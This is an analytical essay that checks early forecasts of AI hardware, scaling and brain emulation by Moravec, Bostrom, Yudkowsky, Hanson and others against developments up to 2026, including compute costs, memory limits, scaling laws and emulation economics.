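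The answer also depends on which machines count. Moravec distinguished universal computers, which can run any program at their rated speed, from specialised ones such as Deep Blue. He thought universality could reduce speed by a factor of ten or more. A graphics chip lies in between, because it reaches its advertised speed only on a narrow range of arithmetic. Modern AI needs that arithmetic, so it makes sense to count graphics chips at their advertised speed here. The home-computer forecast has not yet been tested, but it could still come true, which is a good result for a prediction made 28 years ago.

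### The devices that were supposed to take over

Moravec expected existing methods to last about another decade, giving chips with several processors and over 100,000 MIPS. Towards the end of that decade, engineers would start to mix in components that work by the interference of electron waves. Ordinary transistors stop working well when they become so small that electrons leak through barriers, whereas these components improve as they shrink. At around 0.01 micrometres they would work at room temperature, with more than a thousand times the density of 1998 circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed. Moravec wrote that the pace of progress "may steepen further" as they took over.

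The chips that run AI in 2026 are still made of silicon transistors, which neither quantum-interference devices nor single-molecule switches have replaced. Moravec had said that humanlike robots would probably not need molecular or quantum computers, so the absence of those computers doesn't count against his forecast. But he did count on quantum-interference devices, and he was wrong about that mechanism.

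Bostrom's expectations were more modest and proved more accurate. He thought the silicon technology of the time would reach its physical limit in about 2007, and suggested getting past it by using extreme ultraviolet light to draw finer patterns, stacking layers of circuitry, making larger chips, and connecting many processors. Manufacturers now use all four methods in some form. They draw their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the fast memory beside a data-centre GPU is a stack of chips. Nvidia's largest processors had grown close to the maximum size its suppliers could print, so in 2024 the company began joining two pieces of silicon into one processor.

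The general argument behind Moravec's prediction about devices held up better than the prediction itself. He recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers published detailed reasons why chips could not improve much further, and then progress sped up. Laboratories already had solutions, which the industry adopted once it had a reason to pay for them. The industry found solutions again after 2005, but they were mostly new arrangements of familiar transistors, and progress did not speed up.

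### Memory fell behind

Both Moravec and Bostrom assumed that memory would grow in step with speed. Moravec observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory (eight bits, enough to store one letter) for each operation they could perform in a second. The first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s had a trillion bytes and did a trillion calculations per second. He explained that customers keep the two in balance by spending their next dollar on whichever would do more good. The brain seemed to fit as well, with 10¹⁴ operations per second and, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, 10¹⁴ bytes.

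The ratio of memory to speed has since fallen sharply. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has 270 billion bytes of memory and performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. That is 0.00006 bytes per operation per second, less than one ten-thousandth of what Moravec's rule requires. Storing his 10¹⁴ bytes would take about 370 of these chips, although a small fraction of one chip would provide the speed.

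A second problem is bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processor. In November 1996 Eugene Leitl, a contributor to the extropians mailing list, replied "Not true" to Yudkowsky's statement that computing power doubles every two years. Leitl wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and that designers were hiding this with complicated tricks that made machines unpredictable. He said computers had already entered a "saturation zone". He predicted a jump when massively parallel machines became common, and then a wait for nanotechnology once chip makers could print no finer patterns.

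Leitl was wrong about saturation, because computing power has since grown more than a millionfold. The predicted jump from parallel machines did come, and the complaint about bandwidth was sound. Bandwidth on Nvidia's chips doubles only every 3.4 years. Computing speed has grown faster, so the number of 16-bit operations the chips can perform per byte received has doubled about every two and a half years. This imbalance can greatly reduce performance. LineShine reaches 2,198 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) on the equations used for the main ranking, but only 22 petaflops, one per cent of that speed, on a second test that makes heavier demands on memory.

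The bottleneck for a single copy of a large language model is how fast it can read its weights from memory. Bostrom had concluded that processing speed would be the bottleneck and that forecasters could concentrate on it. To write 50 tokens a second, a model that uses a trillion one-byte weights per token has to read 50 trillion bytes per second, several times what the memory of any one chip can deliver.

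Developers get around this by serving many users together. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to hundreds of conversations before fetching the next. Training similarly runs many examples through the network at once. Buyers probably still spend the next dollar where it helps most, as Moravec assumed, but when every byte gets used hundreds of times, that is often on more speed, so the old balance between speed and memory no longer holds. The failure of the memory assumption therefore didn't stop AI, but it did make running one mind alone much more expensive than one would estimate by counting operations.

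### Who would pay for the big machines

Moravec's largest mistake about hardware was assuming that AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines because nobody would spare a supercomputer for it. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when so many cheap humans were available? He reasoned that physicists needed supercomputers for simulations that had no substitute.

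The comparison is reasonable if each artificial mind needs its own supercomputer. It fails if a developer can train a mind once on a large machine and run copies on small ones, because the cost of the large machine is then spread over every copy. Moravec himself planned to train robots at the factory in exactly this way, but he never applied the idea to the question of who would pay.

Moravec's history of the field supported the same conclusion. Between 1960 and 1990, the computing power that a given sum could buy rose 100,000-fold, yet AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers' machines went from costing millions of dollars to costing thousands. Moravec also listed exceptions, such as chess and oil exploration, where publicity or profit had given AI access to the largest computers. These exceptions implied that a general AI with good commercial prospects would get access too.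 Bostrom came closer to saying so. He acknowledged that AI laboratories would get the hardware sooner if funders recognized what was at stake, and in 2000 he suggested $100 million as the relevant budget.

That was a good guess. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training the company's GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million. Going from a $1,000 budget to $100 million is equivalent to 16.6 doublings, or about 33 years of progress at a doubling every two years. That is almost as large as the gap between Moravec's 500 MIPS and the brain. A cheap machine could not have made up the difference by running longer, because a computer performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need over 3,000 years to complete 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4's training run.

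Most of the recent growth in AI computing power sold came from higher spending, according to Epoch AI data. Buyers spent $3.8 billion on the AI chips Epoch AI tracks in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Computing power per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter rose about fortyfold, or 5.3 doublings. Four of those doublings came from spending and 1.3 from better price-performance.

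These are sales to the whole market, for both running and training models. For large individual models, Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months, or 1.2 to 2 doublings a year. Their own figure for 16-bit speed per dollar comes to about half a doubling a year. On those numbers, cheaper computing explains between a quarter and two fifths of the growth. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, and some comes from longer training runs and keeping the chips busier.

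So Moravec's economic premise was wrong about the mechanism. AI developers didn't wait for computers to become cheap, and they now outbid the scientists who were supposed to have the better claim to the hardware. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 supercomputer list were new, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connected this with AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware.

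The growth that comes from spending also can't continue at this pace for long, because quarterly sales that rose sixteenfold every three years would soon exceed the output of the world economy. If budgets level off without falling, and chips keep improving as they have, the computing power that developers buy each year will double about every two years rather than about every six months, as it did recently.

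## Whether enough hardware was enough for AI

The largest supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005, and single graphics chips reached it in 2017. According to the third premise, human-level AI should follow fairly soon after that. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) presents the argument that if human-level processing power were inexpensive, someone would probably develop the software within two decades. Critics attacked this step more than any other.

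### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's evidence came from the history of the field. In the late 1950s AI researchers used the IBM 704, one of the largest computers of its day, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. For most of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a $100,000 Vax, and a few years later individual researchers had their own $10,000 workstations. Both ran at about 1 MIPS. The machines had become cheaper but hardly any faster. The computing power available to researchers began to rise only after 1990, and within a few years programs could read print, transcribe speech and steer cars across the country.

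Moravec also listed what vision programs could do, or soon would, at each speed:

| Speed | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot against a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

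Moravec noticed that the best method changed with computer speed. At 1 MIPS, carefully handwritten programs worked best. At around 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure could set them better than an overworked programmer. For example, programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, but learned typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. This is the strongest part of Moravec's case because it explains where the software would come from, since faster hardware makes it practical for programs to learn much of what programmers would otherwise have to specify.

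Bostrom drew a narrower conclusion from the same history. The machines of the 1970s and 1980s performed about 10⁶ operations per second, at least 100 million times too few by his estimate of the brain's computing power, so AI could not have succeeded however good the ideas were. The field's failure was therefore no evidence that the software was especially hard to write. That is correct, but it only removes an objection. It doesn't show that faster hardware would have been enough, because the software may have been inadequate too.

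Moravec's history can't show how much of AI's progress came from hardware. Between 1990 and 1998 the computing power available to AI programs rose 500-fold, but researchers were also collecting more data and improving their statistical methods. The role of hardware is clearer in a few cases, such as EQP, a theorem-proving program that settled a 60-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996 after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS, the same program would have needed nearly five years. Chess is a more typical case, because Moravec credited its progress to "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

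### The critics

Vinge came to share the critics' main worry, that people might build computers with enough raw power and still be unable to organise the parts into a superhuman mind. In notes added in 2003 to his 1993 essay, he called this the strongest argument against the Singularity. He also proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows at best with the logarithm of the hardware's speed and memory. Even at that rate, a thousandfold improvement in hardware would add only three times as much effectiveness as a tenfold improvement.

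Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, thought the situation was even worse. His essay *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), written for the website Edge, described a "reverse Moore's Law" by which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors improve. His 1990 laptop had taken an hour to index its files, while his much faster 2000 laptop needed all night. One reason was that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Another was what he called brittleness, meaning that a small mistake can stop a whole program, so software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without unforeseen intellectual achievements.

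Lanier was right about ordinary software, but AI developers found a way around brittleness. The code that defines a language model can be as short as a few hundred lines. Almost everything else is in the weights, and training works only if a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. Such a system degrades gradually before it fails. Lanier had acknowledged in passing that speech recognition and translation were improving, and those were the fields where programs were already learning from statistics.

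The philosopher David Chalmers objected more generally in *The Singularity* (2010) that the history of AI suggested software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, because nobody was close to discovering the algorithms the field needed. He cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 2005 had doubted both hardware extrapolation and any forecast measured in decades. By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind, saying that artificial brains do not have to fit inside a skull and were improving at an astounding rate.

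Shulman and Sandberg looked at the evidence field by field, and in *Why early singularities are softer* Sandberg reported that in many fields the link between better hardware and better AI was "pretty weak, but not non-existent". Hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights that come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year could not replace 1,000 people working for ten.

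The survey's billionfold figure makes the link between hardware and AI progress look weaker than it was, because AI programs never used most of that capacity. By Moravec's account, these programs gained almost no computing power before 1990. A good desktop computer of 2010 was perhaps 100,000 times as fast as the 1 MIPS machines of 1970.

### Yudkowsky's desktop and Hanson's old methods

By 2008 Yudkowsky had abandoned the hardware argument he made in 1996, and he called Moore's law "a red herring" for forecasting AI. In a comment on Hanson's *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008), he guessed that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, though he said there were "no real numbers behind it". By Moravec's figures, a 1996 personal computer ran at roughly 100 MIPS, or 10⁸ operations per second, a millionth of his estimate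 for the brain.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution had produced a badly designed brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so any judgement made within a second has to take fewer than about a hundred steps in a row. He suspected that the brain's huge number of parallel connections mostly compensates for this slowness, and that a processor taking two billion steps a second could manage with far fewer.

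Yudkowsky also contrasted Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second, with Kasparov, who searched "the compressed regularities of chess". A crude algorithm gains little from extra hardware compared with a good one. He therefore said he would not fear Cyc, a project to build AI from facts and rules entered by hand, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

Hanson took the opposite view in 2011, after debating Yudkowsky in person. He wrote that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only a small part of the credit for recent successes. He thought future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources.

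### What was new in AlexNet

The first big test came a year later, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the winning program, now known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Entrants had five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's were wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming graphics cards.

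Most of AlexNet's method was old. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image, and researchers had used such networks to read handwritten digits since 1989. It learned by backpropagation, a procedure well known since 1986 that works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it.

The newer parts of the program were modest. Each artificial neuron used a simpler rule, passing on positive totals and replacing negative ones with zero, which made a test network learn about six times faster. During training, the program also switched off random neurons so that the others would not depend on them. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" said that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

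Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. If one instruction counts as one operation, a 1 MIPS machine would have needed 16,000 years, and a 500 MIPS computer of 1998 would have needed 32 years. But the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, running at full speed, could have trained it in under four days.

So the hardware for AlexNet existed 15 years before AlexNet did. But nobody had given a vision researcher a machine like that, and nobody had a million labelled photographs. The photographs later came from the web, and thousands of people were paid to label them. AlexNet fits Hanson's description well if "old methods" includes old methods trained on far more data. It does not support his sympathy for Cyc, whose founder, Douglas Lenat, he had cited as saying that AI's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Lenat was right that AI needed knowledge, but today's systems acquire it from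 text and pictures rather than from rules that people type in.

### The quantity the early arguments lacked

AlexNet also shows why it mattered that the forecasts of the 1990s left out training compute. A mind that has to learn needs compute for training as well as for running, while one that programmers write by hand needs only their time and the compute to run it.

The early authors could have used their own numbers to estimate how much computation training would take. Bostrom expected machines to learn "in the same way a child does". A twenty-year upbringing lasts about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, which comes to 6 × 10²² operations at Moravec's rate for the brain, or 6 × 10²⁵ at Bostrom's upper limit. A machine as fast as a brain would need twenty years for a single attempt. To finish in three months, it would have to be 80 times as fast, which would take more than six further doublings in speed.

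Neural networks turned out to need even more, because they learn from many more examples than a child does. The usual estimate for a language model's training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is made up of the two operations per weight that it takes to run the network and about four more to work backwards through it and find the corrections.

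Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations. A computer just fast enough to run Chinchilla at 50 tokens a second would have needed 2,700 years to train it. A child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount of text Chinchilla trained on.

The early forecasts therefore set the threshold too low. Computing power equal to a brain's was enough to run a capable system but far from enough to produce one. Developers closed most of that gap by spending much more money than the forecasters had imagined.

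### Changing only the scale

Moravec could only observe that hardware and AI had improved together. To separate the effect of hardware from that of ideas, someone had to keep the method fixed and vary the amount of computing. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction errors fell along smooth curves, some spanning a more than ten-million-fold range.

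Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 more models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, or how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the penalty for having too few weights (N), and the last is the penalty for having too little training text (D). A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

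The formula shows that a developer can waste computing by training too large a model on too little text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its penalties are 0.052 for size and 0.251 for data, or 0.303 in total. Chinchilla used a similar amount of computing, with a quarter as many weights and nearly five times as much text. Its penalties are 0.083 for size and 0.163 for data, or 0.246 in total, and it also beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

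More computing reliably helps, but with diminishing returns. Halving the size penalty takes 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the data penalty takes 12 times as much text, so halving both takes about 90 times as much computing. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) refitted the data and found somewhat different constants, which put the figure closer to 50.

This is close to Vinge's half-joking law, in which multiplying the hardware by a given factor always brings a similar improvement. Vinge offered the law to describe a world without a Singularity, but even under that law, exponential growth in computing would bring steady progress, because the logarithm of computing would grow linearly. Small reductions in loss also turned out to bring large gains in the models' capabilities.

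For this family of methods, the link between hardware and results is strong, and developers can measure it in advance. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Sandberg's "pretty weak" was a fair description of the methods available in 2010, most of which had no such curve. But the formula predicts only the loss, not how low the loss must be before a model can prove a theorem or run a business.

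### How much came from better algorithms

Better methods also reduced the computing needed for a given result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute needed in 2012. Hardware alone, if it doubled every two years, would have improved elevenfold over the same period.

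*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar estimate for text models. It found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Chip performance per dollar improved much more slowly. The paper also found that growth in computing contributed even more to the overall gains than better algorithms did, because developers increased their budgets so quickly.

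On these figures, Yudkowsky was right that algorithms would improve faster than hardware but wrong that hardware would hardly matter. But the estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines an estimate by Ho and colleagues that implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found a gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain appeared only when they compared models across a range of sizes.

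Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for came from the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of computing. Including such effects, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. The exact number is uncertain because they extrapolated from small experiments to the largest models.

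Suppose a new design halves the computing needed for a small training run, and its advantage triples each time the computing budget grows a thousandfold. It then cuts the computing needed by a factor of 2 for a student with one chip, 6 for a university laboratory with a thousand times the student's budget, and 18 for a large company with a million times the student's budget. The company's result depends on the design and the hardware together, so the credit cannot be divided between them.

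This weakens both sides of the old dispute. Without the transformer, the same amount of computing power would have achieved much less, and the transformer would have been of little use on the hardware of 2008. Researchers also need large computers to find out which ideas are useful, since many that look good in small experiments stop helping at scale.

### Running a mind on an old desktop

Today's models allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's guess. A good desktop in 2008 had about 4 billion bytes of memory and could read roughly 10 billion bytes from it each second. A language model with 4 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 2 billion bytes. The desktop could have read the whole model about five times a second, and so produced about five tokens a second, close to the speed of speech. Models of that size can hold a conversation and write simple programs, though they fall well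 short of a capable person.

The same arithmetic gives a much worse result for a 1996 desktop. With 32 million bytes of memory, it could have held at most 64 million weights, and at 100 MIPS it would have produced about one token a second. A model that small can write roughly grammatical sentences but can do little else.

Small models are still improving. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) estimated that the number of weights needed for a given level of performance was halving about every three and a half months. That trend favours Yudkowsky's argument, although small models improve partly by learning from the output of very large ones. None of these small models could have been trained on an old desktop. At 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, the 2008 machine would have needed more than six million years for a training run on the scale of GPT-4's.

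Yudkowsky's guess has not yet been tested as a claim about what an ideal designer could do, but it was badly wrong as a guide to how AI would arrive. Anyone who relied on it in 2008 would have missed the importance of large computers.

Yudkowsky's point about chess has held up better. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, examined tens of thousands of positions a second and was far stronger than Deep Blue, which examined 200 million. AlphaZero did much more arithmetic per position, but it had learned which moves were worth considering, much as Yudkowsky said Kasparov had. These compressed regularities were as valuable as Yudkowsky thought, but finding them took an enormous amount of computing. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself on about 5,000 specialised chips.

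### Predictions about how machines would learn

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rises dramatically with size. He was partly right about the computing required. A network with ten times as many weights also needs about ten times as much text to make good use of them, so its training takes about a hundred times as much computing. But he was wrong to treat this as a barrier. AlexNet had 650,000 neurons, and developers still train the largest models by backpropagation.

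Bostrom's other objection was that backpropagation needs a detailed correction for every output neuron, which seemed hard to supply outside a few well-defined tasks. Predicting text solved that problem. A language model has one output for each possible next token, and the token that actually comes next shows that its output should have been high and the others low. Every page on the web therefore provides these corrections without anyone having to write them.

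Because of these doubts, Bostrom looked to the brain for a better learning rule. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would supply the basic principles in about fifteen years, by 2012. AlexNet appeared that year, but its success did not come from new neuroscience. It used the learning rule he had rejected as biologically unrealistic, and the studies of animal vision that inspired convolutional networks like it dated from around 1960.

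Part of Bostrom's biological argument held up. He cited experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom inferred that the cortex is a general-purpose learner with little built-in knowledge, and that engineers would not need to copy a separate design for each ability. Transformers now process text, images and sound with much the same design.

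Moravec made the best prediction about method, which was that an AI would be trained once at the factory and then copied. Companies already did this with programs for reading print, so each customer's copy arrived fully trained. A three-month training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 13,000 times the 10¹⁴ that might run one copy of the finished model. Moravec's ratio of a thousand was about ten times too low, but the industry does train models once and copy them.

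### The case for a cheaper method

The algorithms-first view still has defenders. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers have yet to discover. He expects a future kind of AI to need about one gaming graphics card, both to run at human speed and to learn from scratch.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and little of it can have evolved since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes thinks the cortex is a nearly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units, and notes that dozens of theories about how they work contradict one another. If he is right, there is an efficient learning method that nobody yet understands. In an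 earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treated the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a machine would need.

Scaling laws don't rule out a method that needs far less compute. They describe particular kinds of network, and transformers and LSTMs already follow different curves, so a new method could follow a much better one. Training with large amounts of compute has worked, but that doesn't show that so much compute is necessary. People also learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models use, which is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible.

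Byrnes's number is harder to defend. He expects training to take a thousand times less computing than language models used in 2022. The largest of those took over 10²⁴ operations, so his estimate is something like 10²¹, or about four months on a chip performing 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is a sixtieth of the computing a human brain would do in twenty years at Moravec's rate. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain does less computing than Moravec thought, or the new method has to learn more efficiently than the brain does.

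Byrnes argues that such a method could still be undiscovered, though he concedes that very profitable technologies rarely stay that way for long. He points to wheeled suitcases, which could have appeared many years before they did, and to the decades researchers spent confused about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Current systems can do original mathematics, which is some evidence against his low opinion of their prospects. But his test is whether an AI can found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and success in mathematics does not show whether one can.

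A method that needs only one graphics card should be easiest to discover in small experiments, which thousands of researchers can afford to run. Over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, small models became less than a hundred times more efficient to train. This is only mild evidence against Byrnes's view, because slow progress within one family of methods is a poor guide to when someone will find another.

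## Whether brain emulation would come first

Some people who expected AI software to be very hard to write thought researchers could instead copy the program for human intelligence that evolution had already produced, by moving it from a brain into a computer. Hanson compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as she knows the language it is written in. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses or cells, and how each unit's state changes with the signals it receives. Researchers who could model every kind of unit, and record the state and connections of each one in a particular person's brain, could build a model that acted like that person, even if they didn't know how the brain as a whole thinks.

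The 2011 blog post *The Singularity and economic history* called emulation the most plausible route to AI for the same reason, but warned that it could take more than 50 years.

The argument depends on scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) term in *Whole Brain Emulation* for being able to model a system at one scale without tracking the details at smaller scales. An engineer can reproduce the logic of a chip without tracking its electric currents in detail, because small changes in current don't turn a 0 into a 1. In turbulent water, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies will get the large ones wrong. If brains also lack scale separation, emulation is infeasible. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones thinks emulation is hopeless because a simulation would have to include individual molecules. Sandberg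 (2014) conceded that emulation was possibly "not even feasible in theory".

Emulation appealed to forecasters because they could estimate how far away it was by comparing the number of neurons in the brain with the trend in computing. They had no similar way to estimate how many insights AI still needed.

### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divided brain emulation into three parts. The first is to scan a preserved brain by cutting it into very thin slices and imaging them finely enough to show every synapse. The second is to interpret the images by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding its synapses and estimating how each part responds to signals. The third is to simulate the result on a computer, along with a body and surroundings. Simulating the body and surroundings would need comparatively little extra computing.

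*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* made two estimates of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing speed to run a human brain in real time. One was based on supercomputers, whose speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years. The other was based on ordinary computers, which took 6.4 years to improve by the same factor.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
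|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |

A project with $1 billion could start 11 years earlier under the first trend and 19 years earlier under the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if modeling the brain at the electrophysiological level was detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

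Prices have since fallen at a rate between their two trends. At the end of 2025, $1 million spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. If that speed doubles every two years, it will reach 10¹⁸ in about 2032 and 10²² in about 2059. Neuron models may need more precise arithmetic than AI does, which would make both dates later.

Memory has turned out to be harder to get than speed, the opposite of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected. About 220 Nvidia B300 chips are fast enough to run a spiking network the size of a human brain at 8-bit precision, but holding it in memory would take about 30,000. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the newest broad assessment of the field, found that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

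### Why Hanson bet on emulation

Hanson (2008), in *Setting the Stage*, estimated from trends that emulation would take "about two to six decades", or until between 2028 and 2068. Most experienced AI researchers thought success in their own field was many decades away, so Hanson guessed emulation would come first. He described the gap between his odds and Yudkowsky's as modest.

Yudkowsky had challenged Hanson a year earlier to name one case where people first reproduced a useful effect by copying biology at a low level, without understanding why it worked. Cars do not imitate the biochemistry of horses, and sonar does not imitate that of bats. Hanson replied that he knew of no important case, but that people do copy other complicated things without understanding them when they care only about inputs and outputs, as when they port software or record music. He added that nobody had wanted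 to copy biological software before.

Moravec was also sceptical. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious.

### The economics of copied workers

Hanson's more original contribution was to work out what would happen to an economy if workers could be copied. In 1994 he imagined an emulated contract lawyer whose wages exceed the cost of running her. She can borrow money to buy hardware for a copy, and the copy can repay the loan from its own wages. If she keeps doing this, the supply of contract lawyers grows until their pay falls to the lowest amount she will accept. One willing lawyer is enough to cause this, and most of the world's contract lawyers could end up being copies of her. Total wealth rises, but the gains go mainly to people who own capital.

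Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) applied the idea to economic growth. He compared jobs to a landscape, with those that people do best on high ground, and machines to a rising sea. Until now, each rise has flooded a few jobs and made the remaining ones more valuable. Emulations would be about as good as people at nearly everything, so a small fall in their cost would flood many jobs at once. Growth would then speed up because factories can make workers faster than families can raise them, and those workers would get cheaper as fast as computers do.

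Hanson based his estimate of how much growth would speed up on two past changes. The economy grew about 250 times as fast after the change from hunting to farming, and about 60 times as fast after the change from farming to industry. He concluded that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up to doubling somewhere between once a week and once a month, but his multipliers give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Two past cases are also very little evidence for such an estimate.

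Hanson's economic argument applies to any software that could replace people in most jobs, not only to scanned brains. AI companies already train a model once and then run many copies, as he expected emulation companies to do. His growth forecast was conditional on machines doing most important mental tasks as well as people, so it remains untested until they do.

### How emulation could lead to a hard takeoff

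Shulman argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) that the first workers worth copying would be the engineers who build emulations. Once it costs less to run an emulated engineer than to hire a human one, the project is limited only by its hardware. He described the feedback in words that amount to this equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The number of researchers at work is h times e. Their work adds to s, which raises e, so the same hardware can run more of them.

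Shulman wrote that if a project had ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling, the result would be "an immediate explosion", but the equation supports a weaker conclusion. With ten times the hardware, every step takes a tenth of the time, but whether each doubling takes longer or shorter than the last depends only on how e changes with s. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, growth slows down however much hardware there is.

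Even so, the speed-up could be enormous, though smaller than the equation implies. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of emulations takes 10,000 researcher-years. The equation gives a year for a company with 10,000 engineers and about nine hours for a government running ten million copies in its data centres. The government would need longer than that because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The equation treats researcher-years as interchangeable, and Sandberg's doubts about that assumption apply here too.

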